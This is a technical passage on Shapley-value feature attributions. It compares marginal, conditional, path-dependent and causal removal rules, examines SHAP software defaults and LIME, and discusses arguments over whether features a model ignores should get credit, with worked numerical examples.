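Sarpong and Commey outline the proof for the classical Shapley properties, which shows why. It begins with games in which a group T earns 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T never change the result, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so they split the 1 equally. Once φ₀ has been subtracted, every other game is a weighted sum of these games, so additivity fixes its scores.

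In the conditional column, subtracting φ₀ = 0.4 leaves 0.4 for symptom 1 alone, −0.4 for symptom 2 alone and −0.4 for the pair. The two single-symptom scores sum to zero, so the pair adds a further −0.4, which SHAP splits equally between the symptoms. Symptom 1 gets 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and symptom 2 gets −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6.

This argument applies only once every set of features has a value. It doesn't involve the data or what a missing feature means, so it gives no reason to prefer one column over another. Consistency doesn't help choose between reconstruction functions for one model either, because it compares two models under the same function.

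The theorem does restrict how a method may summarise the game. Lundberg and Lee conclude that any additive method whose scores are not Shapley values violates local accuracy or consistency. LIME with its usual settings is one such method. Whether that is a serious fault is a separate question from how LIME removes features.

### Kernel SHAP and its background data

Kernel SHAP works with any model and estimates Shapley values by regression on masks, much as LIME fits its coefficients. According to ModelOriented's *Kernel SHAP*, the manual for an R package, the software estimates v(S) for each mask by averaging predictions over the background records, then subtracts the average prediction on the original background. It then regresses the results on the masks to get the scores, which are constrained to add up to the instance's prediction minus the background average.

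This is marginal removal when the background is a sample of real records, but the background argument in the Python package can also produce other removal rules. According to SHAP's documentation, a background of all zeros sets removed features to zero. A single row of column means gives mean substitution. The documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference value or a k-means summary for larger ones. An analyst who follows this advice to save time may therefore switch from marginal removal to a fixed baseline, which changes what the explanation measures.

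The regression has its own default that can change the scores. Lundberg and Lee require a fit with no penalty to recover Shapley values, but since version 0.47 the SHAP package has by default selected ten features and given the others a score of zero. Suppose a model adds up twenty features, each of which contributes 1 for the instance. Every Shapley value is 1, but with the default, ten features get about 2 each and the other ten get zero. The scores still add up to the correct total of 20, so checking the sum will not reveal the problem. Raising the limit to the number of features avoids it.

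By default, SHAP evaluates the model 2d + 2,048 times, where d is the number of features. With eleven features, that is enough to cover all 2,048 masks. With twenty, it covers about 0.2% of them, so the scores depend on which masks the software samples.

### Two modes of Tree SHAP

Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate Shapley values without sampling masks. It has two modes, and they remove features differently.

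The interventional mode uses marginal removal with a background dataset. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random records because the running time grows in proportion to their number. The path-dependent mode needs no background dataset. It follows the instance's branch when a split uses a kept feature, but follows both branches when a split uses a removed feature, weighting each by the share of training records that went that way.

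Users can switch modes without noticing. Since version 0.47, SHAP has defaulted to the interventional mode if the user supplies background data and to the path-dependent mode otherwise. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) had already noted that the software used the interventional mode by default whenever someone provided a reference dataset. In shapiq, another Python package, the default is path-dependent and the user has to request the interventional mode by name.

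Sarpong and Commey describe the path-dependent value function as an empirical conditional expectation along the tree's splits. It matches the true conditional expectation only in favourable cases. For example, suppose a tree counts symptoms, f = x₁ + x₂, splitting on symptom 1 at the root and symptom 2 below, and the patient has both. If only symptom 1 is kept, the algorithm follows the branch for patients with symptom 1, where 40 of 50 training records also have symptom 2. The value is therefore 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, the correct conditional average.

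If only symptom 2 is kept, the algorithm starts at the root and gives each branch a weight of one half. It then follows symptom 2 in both branches and returns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The correct conditional average is again 1.8, because 80% of patients with symptom 2 also have symptom 1. The algorithm's result is too low because it sets the weights at the root before it reaches symptom 2 further down the tree, and it does not go back to adjust them.

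The scores therefore depend on how the tree is arranged, even when the function is the same.

| Arrangement of x₁ + x₂ | v(symptom 1) | v(symptom 2) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, symptom 1 at the root | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| One tree, symptom 2 at the root | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Two trees with one symptom each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exact conditional removal, any arrangement | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

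The symptoms play identical roles in the function and the data, so there is no good reason to give one nearly twice the credit of the other. The interventional mode gives each symptom 0.5 in all three arrangements because it uses only the model's outputs. With two separate trees, the path-dependent values equal the marginal ones because neither tree contains both symptoms, so neither can reflect how they are related.

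Covert and colleagues put this rule in its own category, the "tree distribution", separate from conditional and marginal removal. It also fails their test of consistency with a data distribution. In the first tree, keeping symptom 1 implies that 80% of patients with symptom 1 have symptom 2, compared with 20% of patients without symptom 1. Keeping symptom 2 implies that half of patients have symptom 1, whether or not they have symptom 2. No dataset can satisfy both, because the symptoms are strongly related in the first case and unrelated in the second.

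Speed used to be the main practical argument for the path-dependent mode, but an algorithm that Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) present in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* weakens that argument. By their own timings, it explains 3 million records with 127 features against a background of 5 million in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method. They also call background data the most accurate way to treat missing features, which is true if the goal is marginal removal but not if it is conditional removal.

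The mode also limits which outputs Tree SHAP can explain. For a two-class model from XGBoost, a library for tree ensembles, the default scores are in log-odds. According to SHAP's documentation, Tree SHAP can explain probabilities only in the interventional mode. Kernel SHAP can also report log-odds, but it averages the probabilities before converting them. Suppose the background has two patients with predicted probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Tree SHAP averages their log-odds, 0 and 2.20, to get φ₀ = 1.10. Kernel SHAP averages the probabilities to 0.7 and converts that to log-odds of 0.85. For the same prediction, the two methods' scores therefore have totals that differ by 0.25, even though both use log-odds and the same background.

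### Deep SHAP and the maskers

Deep SHAP is a fast approximation for neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. Lundberg and Lee originally interpreted the reference as the mean input, the last step of their chain. In later descriptions, such as *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019), removed features take their values from a background sample. The current SHAP implementation averages over many such samples to approximate marginal removal.

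Even with a single baseline, Deep SHAP's scores can differ from the Shapley values. Suppose a network computes h = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 and applies a ReLU, which returns h if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Between the baseline (0,0) and the instance (1,1), h rises by 3, from −1 to 2, but the output rises by only 2, from 0 to 2. Deep SHAP therefore scales each input's effect on h by 2/3, which gives 1.33 for x₁ and 0.67 for x₂. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because changing x₁ alone raises the output to 1 and changing x₂ alone leaves it at 0. Sarpong and Commey describe the approximation as exact for linear layers combined with ReLUs and a single fixed baseline, but this example shows that it can be inexact under those conditions.

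For images and text, the package separates removal from the rest of the calculation. A function called a masker implements h_x by taking a mask and an instance and returning one or more rebuilt inputs. The software then averages the model's outputs over these inputs. In SHAP's *Using a custom masker* example, the masker multiplies each record in a census dataset by its mask, so removing someone's age sets it to 0, the age of a newborn. Code chosen for convenience can easily end up defining what "missing" means.

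SHAP's image masker can fill hidden regions with fixed values, a blurred copy of the picture, or the output of one of two inpainting algorithms, which extend the surrounding pixels into the gap. Inpainting uses the kept pixels, as conditional removal does, but it produces one fill instead of averaging over plausible ones. The text masker replaces hidden tokens (words or pieces of words) with the language model's mask symbol, or with an ellipsis if the model has none. It can also collapse a run of hidden tokens into one symbol. According to SHAP's documentation, the text masker returns only one version of the text, so there is no averaging. SHAP's usual rule for text is therefore closer to a fixed baseline than to the definition or to Kernel SHAP's treatment of tables.

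### Does LIME substitute the mean?

In most of what LIME does, its reconstruction function is not equivalent to mean substitution, although Lundberg and Lee state that it is. Mean substitution is the last step in their chain of approximations, so if they were right, LIME and a simple version of SHAP would process the same inputs and differ only in the regression.

For text, LIME removes a word by deleting every copy, which sets its count to zero. Mean substitution would set the count to the word's average across all documents. The two methods nearly agree for a rare word that occurs once in every 50 documents, because its average count is 0.02. But if a common word like "the" occurs six times in an average document, mean substitution would set its count to six, and a text that already contains it six times would not change.

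For images, mean substitution would replace each pixel with the average value at that position across the dataset. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as using an average of neighbouring pixels, which is an average within one picture. LIME's software similarly fills a patch with its own mean colour, so a patch of blue sky stays blue, whereas mean substitution would give it the dataset's average colour. The original LIME paper uses a uniform grey, which is closer to mean substitution. Sarpong and Commey note that the mean image of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is uniformly grey, so for a model trained on it the two methods are roughly equivalent if LIME uses the same shade. Uniform grey would poorly match the average of aligned chest X-rays, which is a blurred chest.

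For tabular data, LIME draws replacement values from the other bins, and its scores differ from those of mean substitution even when both of SHAP's assumptions are true. In the earlier example with f(x) = x, LIME gives the instance 3.5 a coefficient of 2.0, while mean substitution gives it a score of 1.5.

Kernel SHAP does not depend on this claim, because its regression recovers Shapley values for any reconstruction function as long as it uses the right weights and no penalty. But anyone who accepts the claim will attribute every disagreement between LIME and SHAP to the weights, even though the two programs have often run the model on different inputs.

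### The same inputs with different weights

Giving both regressions the same rebuilt inputs isolates the effect of the weights. For example, for the model f = x₁x₂x₃ at the instance (1,1,1), with a baseline of zeros, the output is 1 when all three features are kept and 0 when any are removed.

Kernel SHAP gives a mask with k of d features a weight of

π(k) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of masks of that size. The formula gives an infinite weight when k is 0 or d, so the software forces the fitted formula to match the model exactly on the empty and full masks. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for all six masks in between. The only difference from an equally weighted regression is therefore the exact match at the two ends.

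SHAP's fitted formula has to rise from 0 on the empty mask to 1 on the full mask, and the three features are interchangeable, so each gets 1/3. If all eight masks have equal weight instead, each feature's score is the average output with it minus the average output without it. Feature 1 then gets 1/4, because one of the four masks that keep it has an output of 1 and the masks that remove it all have an output of 0. LIME's regression approaches this result as its kernel becomes very wide, if all masks are equally likely and there is no penalty. Game theorists call this score the Banzhaf value, and Nadel and Wettenstein note that it has all the classical properties of the Shapley value except efficiency. Here the scores sum to 0.75 although the output rises by 1, because the fitted formula is −0.25 on the empty mask and 0.5 on the full one.

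The same comparison works with averaged outputs. Suppose the background features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Removing a feature then halves the expected output, which is 1 with all three features kept, 1/2 with two, 1/4 with one and 1/8 with none. Each feature's Shapley value is (1 − 1/8)/3 = 0.292. With equal weights, the value is the average gain from adding the feature to each subset of the other two, (1/8 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2)/4 = 0.281.

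| Score of each feature | Zero baseline | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley weights | 0.333 | 0.292 |
| Equal weights | 0.250 | 0.281 |

Replacing the baseline with the background lowers the Shapley-weighted score and raises the equally weighted one, shrinking the gap between them from 0.083 to 0.010. The gap between LIME and SHAP under one removal rule is therefore a poor guide to the gap under another.

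LIME rarely uses equal weights. Its kernel for tabular data has the same effect as keeping each feature with some probability p, which makes one mask size typical. With the zero baseline, feature 1 matters only if the other two are present, so its coefficient is p². A very wide kernel gives p = 0.5 and a score of 0.25. A very narrow one pushes p towards 1, and each feature's score towards 1, which is the loss from removing that feature alone. SHAP averages over all mask sizes, so the Shapley value is the average of p² over all values of p from 0 to 1, which is 1/3.

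If all masks are equally likely and LIME uses its default kernel width for tables, p is about 0.57 and the score is 0.33. This score is close to the Shapley value only by coincidence. For a product of ten features, the same default gives each feature a score of about 0.003, while the Shapley value is 0.1.

Kernel SHAP is also less local than LIME, whose weights fall steadily as more features are removed. With ten features, Kernel SHAP gives a mask that removes nine the same weight as a mask that removes one, and about 70 times the weight of a mask that removes five. Lundberg and Lee compared the methods on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and another that used 3 of 100, with 200 repeated estimates at each sample size. They found that LIME's scores could differ substantially from the Shapley values. More samples cannot remove such a difference when the two regressions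 have different targets.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people prefer the Shapley split. In one task, 30 people divided up a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. In the other, 52 people divided a $5 prize among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, where the prize depended only on the best result. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. But equal weights give the same scores as Shapley weights in both tasks: 1 for each symptom when both are present, and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. The results are therefore evidence against LIME as Lundberg and Lee ran it, but not against equal weights. The study also gives no evidence about which removal rule to use, because the stories made clear what it meant for a symptom or a man to be absent.

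The SHAP package does not always use Shapley weights. Its image example uses the Partition explainer by default, which divides the image into nested regions and considers only masks that fit this hierarchy. According to the SHAP documentation, the resulting scores are Owen values. If features 1 and 2 of the x₁x₂x₃ example form a group, the group and feature 3 each get half of the total, and the group's half is then split between its two features. With the zero baseline, features 1, 2 and 3 score 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, whereas their Shapley values are 0.333 each.

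### LIME and SHAP side by side

The table gives the usual behaviour of the software. Most of the entries are defaults that a user can change.

| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Removed value in a table | random draw from a different bin or category | values from background records, averaged; path-dependent Tree SHAP uses training counts at each split |
| Removed word | deleted | replaced with a mask symbol or an ellipsis |
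| Removed image region | filled with its own mean colour, or a fixed colour | fixed values, blur or inpainting |
| Weights on masks | fall with distance from the instance | Shapley weights, with an exact match on the full and empty masks; Owen values for nested groups |
| Regularisation | feature selection and a small penalty | Kernel SHAP selects ten features; Tree SHAP has none |
| Sum of the scores | no fixed total | f(x) − φ₀, in the units of the chosen output |

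An analyst who replaces LIME with SHAP usually changes several parts of the method at once. To find out which one caused a change in the scores, she can write a masker that reproduces LIME's rule for removing words or image patches and pass it to SHAP. This is harder for tables, because LIME may change a feature's value even when it counts that feature as kept.

### What a published SHAP result should state

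Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, though no professional body has adopted it. Five items are enough to determine what a SHAP score measures: the model and output, the features and any grouping, the background, the value function, and the method of sampling masks. Another item covers the precision of the estimate, including the number of samples, random seeds and uncertainty. The remaining four cover the method's mathematical properties, checks that the scores respond to the model and the data, measures of faithfulness or stability, and known weaknesses in the setting.

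The value function is the easiest item to omit because the word "SHAP" seems to specify it. For the patient with only symptom 1, a reported "SHAP value of symptom 1" could be 0.2, 0.05 or 0.125, depending on the value function. Sarpong and Commey call such a number underdetermined. Adding "Kernel SHAP" rules out little because the background may be a sample or a single row, and "Tree SHAP" doesn't specify the mode.

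In their worked example, they explain a credit model with 14 features. They state that the output is the probability of default, the removal rule is interventional, and the background is 1,000 records from the training data, so a reader could reproduce most of the calculation. They also claim there is no sampling error because Tree SHAP is exact, but this is true only for those 1,000 records. If the records are a random sample of the training data, a different sample would give slightly different scores, with a 95% margin of error of about 6% of the standard deviation of the single-reference attributions.

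A SHAP result also needs the software version, which is not among the ten items. Version 0.47 changed Kernel SHAP's feature selection and the rule for choosing Tree SHAP's mode, so the same script may produce different scores after an update. A sufficient statement can still be short: "interventional Tree SHAP, package version 0.47, log-odds of default, background of 1,000 approved applicants drawn at random with seed 1, no grouping of features."

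## Whether a feature the model ignores should receive credit

Two analysts can each state exactly how they removed features and still disagree about whether a feature that the model never uses can help to explain its output. In the running example, the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, the patient has both symptoms, and 80% of patients with symptom 2 also have symptom 1. Marginal removal gives symptom 2 a score of 0, and conditional removal gives it 0.15. Both scores are exact, so better estimation won't remove the difference.

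### The causal argument for zero

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that symptom 2 must get zero. Their argument has four steps.

1. An explanation describes what the model's inputs do to its output. The inputs cause the output in the plain sense that a program computes one from the other. How symptoms affect each other in patients is a separate matter.
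2. Finding out what a cause does means setting it, which differs from observing it. Judea Pearl's do-operator marks the difference. E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, while E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average after someone sets X to x in every case.
3. The patient's real symptoms are distinct from the entries in her record. The symptoms determine the entries, but no entry affects another. Overwriting the entry for symptom 2 leaves the entry for symptom 1 as it was.
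4. When an analyst sets the kept inputs, the removed inputs therefore keep the distribution they already had: E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The right-hand side of the last equation is marginal removal. With 100 patient records, conditional removal averages the output over the 50 patients who have symptom 2, which gives 0.8. The intervention instead sets symptom 2 to 1 in all 100 records. Symptom 1 is still 1 in 50 of them, so the average output stays at 0.5 and symptom 2 has no effect.

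The argument depends mostly on Step 3, which separates the record from the patient, so the analyst doesn't need to know what causes what in medicine. Step 3 also reverses Lundberg and Lee's account of SHAP, in which marginal removal only approximates conditional removal. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal removal gives the right quantity, and that researchers who estimate the conditional distribution more accurately are improving the wrong thing.

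Their experiments add little to the argument. They used linear models and defined a feature's correct attribution as αᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Marginal removal came closer to this target in 1,000 runs with simulated Gaussian features and 1,000 with smartphone sensor data. For a linear model, this target is the marginal Shapley value, so marginal removal could miss it only through sampling error. Aas and colleagues had done the reverse, taking the exact conditional value as the truth in their simulations, so neither set of experiments can show which value is correct.

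### Requiring zero as an axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi reach the same conclusion from axioms. The classical null property gives zero to a player who never changes the game's value v. Their version, which they call Dummy, gives zero to a feature that never changes the model's output f, whatever values the other features take. Symptom 2 never changes f, but under conditional removal it raises v from 0.5 with nothing kept to 0.8 with only Symptom 2 kept. Its score of 0.15 is therefore consistent with the classical property but violates Dummy.

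The violation can be large. In one of their examples, the model is f = y² and the instance has x = y = 5, so its output is 25. Almost all other records have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, which makes the average output about 2.5. No other record has x = 5, so knowing x is enough to determine y. Conditional removal therefore splits the difference of 22.5 equally between the two features, giving 11.25 to x even though the model doesn't use it.

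They saw the same thing in a model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, yet conditional removal gave non-zero scores to the other seven. This was partly because the estimator matched records exactly on continuous measurements. When no other record shares any of a patient's values, that estimator gives every feature an equal score. A better estimator would change the seven scores but would not generally make them zero.

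Under a second axiom, demand monotonicity, if a model's output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature should not lower its score. Conditional removal can violate this axiom. Take the model 100x + y and three equally common records, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Conditional removal gives y a score of about 16.1 for the record (1, 0), but about −7.9 for (1, 1), where y and the output are both higher by 1. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so learning that y = 0 raises the expected output. The scores alone would suggest that raising y lowers the output.

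Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, under some technical conditions, Shapley values with a fixed baseline are the only attributions that satisfy Dummy, demand monotonicity, linearity, symmetry and independence from units. Averaging over many baselines preserves Dummy and demand monotonicity, so marginal removal satisfies both. Unlike the theorem for SHAP, their theorem restricts the value function, because its axioms refer to f. But it assumes Dummy, which is the point in dispute, so it can't be used to argue against someone who rejects Dummy.

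One of their other objections seems to me mistaken in its general form.

They state that conditional removal breaks linearity, so the scores for a sum of two models may not equal the sum of the models' scores. Their example scores y² with y as the only feature, x with x as the only feature, and y² + x with both. If both features are included in all three cases, each feature gets 11.25 for y², 2 for x and 13.25 for y² + x, as linearity requires. The example does show a different weakness, that conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists, including ones the model ignores.

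### The argument from information

The case for conditional removal starts from a different idea of what removing a feature means. Aas and colleagues warn that treating dependent features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give a fuller argument, also in four steps, in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*.

1. Someone who asks why a patient got a high score wants to know which facts about her account for it.
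2. Removing a fact means no longer knowing it, while still knowing everything else. If symptom 1 is unknown and symptom 2 is present, symptom 1 is probably present too. Marginal removal discards that evidence.
3. The model's formula is a poor guide to what it relies on, because many formulas give the same output for every patient who could exist.
4. Two models that agree on all such patients should therefore get the same explanation. Conditional removal guarantees this, because it depends only on the model's outputs for inputs that occur.

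On this view, a feature's score measures how much the prediction depends on the information in that feature, and symptom 2 carries some of the information in symptom 1. The consistency argument from probability theory supports step 2.

This argument relies on Step 4 as the opposing argument relies on Dummy, and the two conflict whenever an unused feature is correlated with a used one. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) avoids the conflict by weakening Dummy to require a score of zero only if neither the model nor the density of the data depends on the feature. The density depends on Symptom 2, so the weaker axiom permits its score of 0.15.

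Frye and colleagues also checked whether conditional scores track useful information. They used ten yes-or-no features about other drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed Shapley values from the gains in accuracy. When averaged over the data, the conditional scores of a single forest trained on all ten features agreed with these values. A researcher can therefore use one model to learn which features help predict the label. The check does not show which features that model uses, which is what Janzing and colleagues want to know.

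### Exact copies

Duplicated features show what each position gives up. Suppose that symptoms 1 and 2 always occur together and that half of all patients have them. The four models in the table all return 1 for patients with the symptoms and 0 for the others. The table gives the scores of symptoms 1 and 2, in that order, for a patient with both.

| Model | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
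|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5.5, −5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Janzing and colleagues argue against conditional removal by pointing to the first row, where it gives half the credit to a feature the model never reads. A hospital engineer would agree with them, because if the device that records symptom 2 fails, the first model is unaffected and the second is useless. Only the marginal scores show this difference.

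The last row supports the other side. Its model is x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂), and the added term is zero for every patient. Marginal removal still gives scores about five times the size of the output, with opposite signs. These scores correctly describe what would happen if someone edited one entry and not the other. But a doctor reading them would think that symptom 2 counts heavily against the diagnosis, although it has never lowered any patient's prediction.

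### Proxies for a protected attribute

Both sides appeal to fairness. Frye and colleagues point out that a developer can rewrite a model so that it reconstructs gender from the other features instead of taking it as an input. The predictions stay the same, but the marginal score for gender drops to zero.

They tested a version of this on census records of about 49,000 people, using a neural network that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. They then trained the network further, penalizing any change in its output when they switched only the entry for sex. The new network was as accurate as the old one and made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Its average marginal score for sex was zero, but the conditional scores for the two networks were similar. An auditor who relied on marginal scores would have concluded that the developer had fixed the problem.

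Sundararajan and Najmi worry instead that conditional removal could lead a regulator to conclude wrongly that a developer broke a rule. Suppose the rule forbids a model from using sex as a feature, and the model ignores it. Conditional removal may still give sex a substantial score.

A lending example with the same frequencies as the two symptoms shows why neither score is enough. Feature 1 is living in a certain district, feature 2 is belonging to a protected group, and the lender approves everyone in the district. It approves 80% of the group's members and 20% of other people. For a member who lives in the district, group membership scores 0 under marginal removal and 0.15 under conditional removal. The score of 0 does not reflect the 60-point gap between the two approval rates, and the score of 0.15 reflects it only weakly, since it is half the difference between the members' approval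 rate of 80% and the overall rate of 50%. An auditor studying unequal outcomes would do better to report the two approval rates.

If feature 1 were instead a record of repaying earlier loans, with the same frequencies, every score would stay the same. Yet many people would see repayment as a fair reason for approval and residence as a proxy. The conditional score can show that outcomes differ between groups, but not whether the difference is justified.

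### The loan and gene experiments

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on the application. They call marginal removal true to the model and conditional removal true to the data. Their first example uses health survey data on 25,535 people and a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model doesn't use body mass index. When they included it in the explanation, marginal removal gave it no credit, while conditional removal gave it some and lowered the scores of the other features.

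In their first application, Chen and colleagues considered loan applicants who want to lower their predicted risk of default. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each rule. Starting at the top of each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their means and recorded the predicted log-odds after each replacement. The log-odds fell much further under the marginal ranking.

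That result was nearly inevitable, because replacing a feature with its mean in a linear model changes the output by exactly the feature's marginal score. Replacing the features with the largest marginal scores first therefore lowers the output fastest, while following a conditional ranking can waste steps on features that the model ignores. The experiment also assumes that an applicant can change one feature while the rest stay fixed. Someone who pays off a credit card may change her debt ratio, her credit score and her number of open accounts at once. The experiment illustrates a use for marginal scores, but it does not test them on changes that real applicants can make.

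In the second application, a search for genes, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They then fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. In a random ranking, about 4 of the 40 would appear in the first 100. Both removal rules did better than that, and conditional removal found more of the 40 than marginal removal throughout the ranking.

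When several genes rise and fall together, the Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, which may include a gene that affects the drug response. Conditional removal helps by giving the dropped genes some credit. It also credits correlated genes that have no effect on the response, so a high score marks a gene as worth testing but does not show that it is a cause.

Changing the model worked about as well as changing the removal rule. With marginal removal, Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features, recovered more true genes than the Lasso did. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for conditional removal took six hours on a laptop. If scientists can choose their model, this weakens the practical case for conditional removal, but an auditor who has to explain someone else's model can't switch to another one.

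### Objections to both rules

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, advise against explanations based on the Shapley value except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. They argue that the Shapley value brings in mathematical properties that people may not expect of an explanation, and that the game does not match the uses its supporters propose. Chen and colleagues take them to mean that the existence of two rival rules is an irreconcilable problem, and reply that each rule is meaningful in its proper context.

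Even after this reply, each rule still has a problem in the setting it is meant for. Conditional scores change when an analyst adds redundant columns, even though the patient, the model and the available information stay the same. In the running example, symptom 1 scores 0.35 and symptom 2 scores 0.15. If the table contains symptom 2 twice, symptom 1 falls to 0.30 and each copy gets 0.10. With nine copies, symptom 1 gets 0.23 and the copies share 0.27, so the columns the model ignores get more credit than the one it uses.

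Marginal scores don't have this problem, because they give zero to a copy the model doesn't use. But they depend on the model's outputs for records that no patient could have, as in the earlier example of the model 11x₁ − 10x₂.

Ruling out impossible records can also deny credit to a feature the model uses. In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) explain a rejected loan application using a table in which age determines life stage, such as "middle" for an applicant aged 35. Kernel SHAP ranks life stage first, with a score of 0.23, partly because it runs the model on impossible records, such as a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". Their method allows only records in which life stage matches age, and life stage then scores exactly zero, though they note that this need not happen in other cases. Someone interested in how the model itself behaves might object that it does respond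 to life stage, since changing that column altered the output enough to rank it first.

### Changing the world instead of the record

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, accept most of the causal argument for marginal removal but reject its third step. They also define v(S) as E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], but their intervention acts on the real feature rather than its entry in the record. If it changes other real features, the model's inputs for those features change too. They call their scores causal Shapley values because other researchers already use "interventional" for marginal removal.

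In their bicycle rental example, season affects temperature, temperature affects rentals, and the model uses only temperature. The following numbers are invented. Half the days are in summer and half in winter. Summer days are on average 8°C warmer than the yearly mean, and winter days 8°C colder. The model adds 10 rentals to the yearly average for each degree above the mean. On a cool summer day, 5°C above the yearly mean, it predicts 50 more rentals than average.

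Setting the season to summer raises the expected temperature by 8°C and the expected prediction by 80. Setting the temperature to the day's value raises the prediction by 50, whatever the season, so the scores depend on which feature is set first.

| Order | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Season first | 80 | −30 |
| Temperature first | 0 | 50 |
| Average (causal Shapley value) | 40 | 10 |

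If the season comes first, temperature gets −30 because the day is 3°C cooler than a normal summer day.

Heskes and colleagues split each contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the expected output when the feature is set to its actual value and the distribution of the features still missing stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution responds to the intervention. Season has no direct effect because the model doesn't use it. Its indirect effect is 80 if temperature is still missing and 0 if temperature is already set, which averages to 40. Temperature has only a direct effect, because changing the temperature does not change the season. That effect is −30 if season is already set and 50 if it isn't. Marginal removal includes no indirect effects, so it gives season 0 and temperature 50.

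Heskes and colleagues consider the marginal result counterintuitive. Marginal removal gives the same explanation for two 13°C days, one in autumn and one in winter, although 13°C is cool for autumn and warm for winter. A defender of marginal removal can answer that the explanations should be identical because the model treats the two days identically.

Conditional removal also assigns 40 to season in this example, but it would do so whatever caused the correlation. The next table varies that cause while keeping the same frequencies and the same model, which uses only feature 2. Each entry is the score of the unused feature 1, and feature 2 gets the rest of the 50.

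| Rule | 1 causes 2 | 2 causes 1 | Hidden common cause | Each affects the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Causal | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Asymmetric conditional | 80 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Asymmetric causal | 80 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Causal Shapley values credit an unused feature only if changing it would change a feature that the model uses. In the example at the start of this section, the credit for symptom 2 therefore depends on how the two symptoms are causally related. If symptom 2 causes symptom 1, as a fever might cause a headache, and nothing else links them, symptom 2 gets 0.15. If symptom 1 causes symptom 2, or one disease causes both, symptom 2 gets 0.

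### Giving root causes the credit

The last two rows of the table use a separate method. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps conditional removal but averages over only some of the orders in which features can enter. It drops the symmetry axiom because, when one feature fully determines another, an analyst may want to give all the credit to the cause instead of splitting it equally. The distal version counts only orders in which known causes come before their effects, and the proximate version counts only the reverse. In the bicycle example, the distal version gives season 80 and temperature −30.

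A few known causal relations are enough to restrict the order in which features enter. For a model of income based on census data, Frye, Rowat and Feige placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education and occupation, and left the order within each group free. Only one in 495 of the possible orders meets this restriction. Sex had a fairly small score under ordinary conditional removal but the largest under the restricted orders, where it accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. Its score rose because sex now enters before marital status, occupation and working hours, and so gets credit for the information it carries about them.

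In the lending example, the order can reflect a judgement about fairness. If the auditor considers repayment history an acceptable reason for approval, she can enter it first, and group membership then adds nothing. If she considers residence an unacceptable reason, she can enter membership first, and it then scores 0.3. Because the scores depend on her judgement, readers need to know which order she used.

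Heskes and colleagues argue that causal knowledge belongs in the value function, which makes it unnecessary to restrict the orders. One reason is that when the features share a hidden common cause, the asymmetric conditional method has no order to impose and, as the table shows, still gives the unused feature 40. Heskes and colleagues also show that asymmetric scores can change abruptly. Suppose the model returns 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1, and the features are independent and evenly split. When the output is 1, each feature gets 0.25. If the analyst declares that feature 1 comes first, through a causal link of zero strength, feature 1 gets 0 and feature 2 gets 0.5, although neither the data nor the model has changed.

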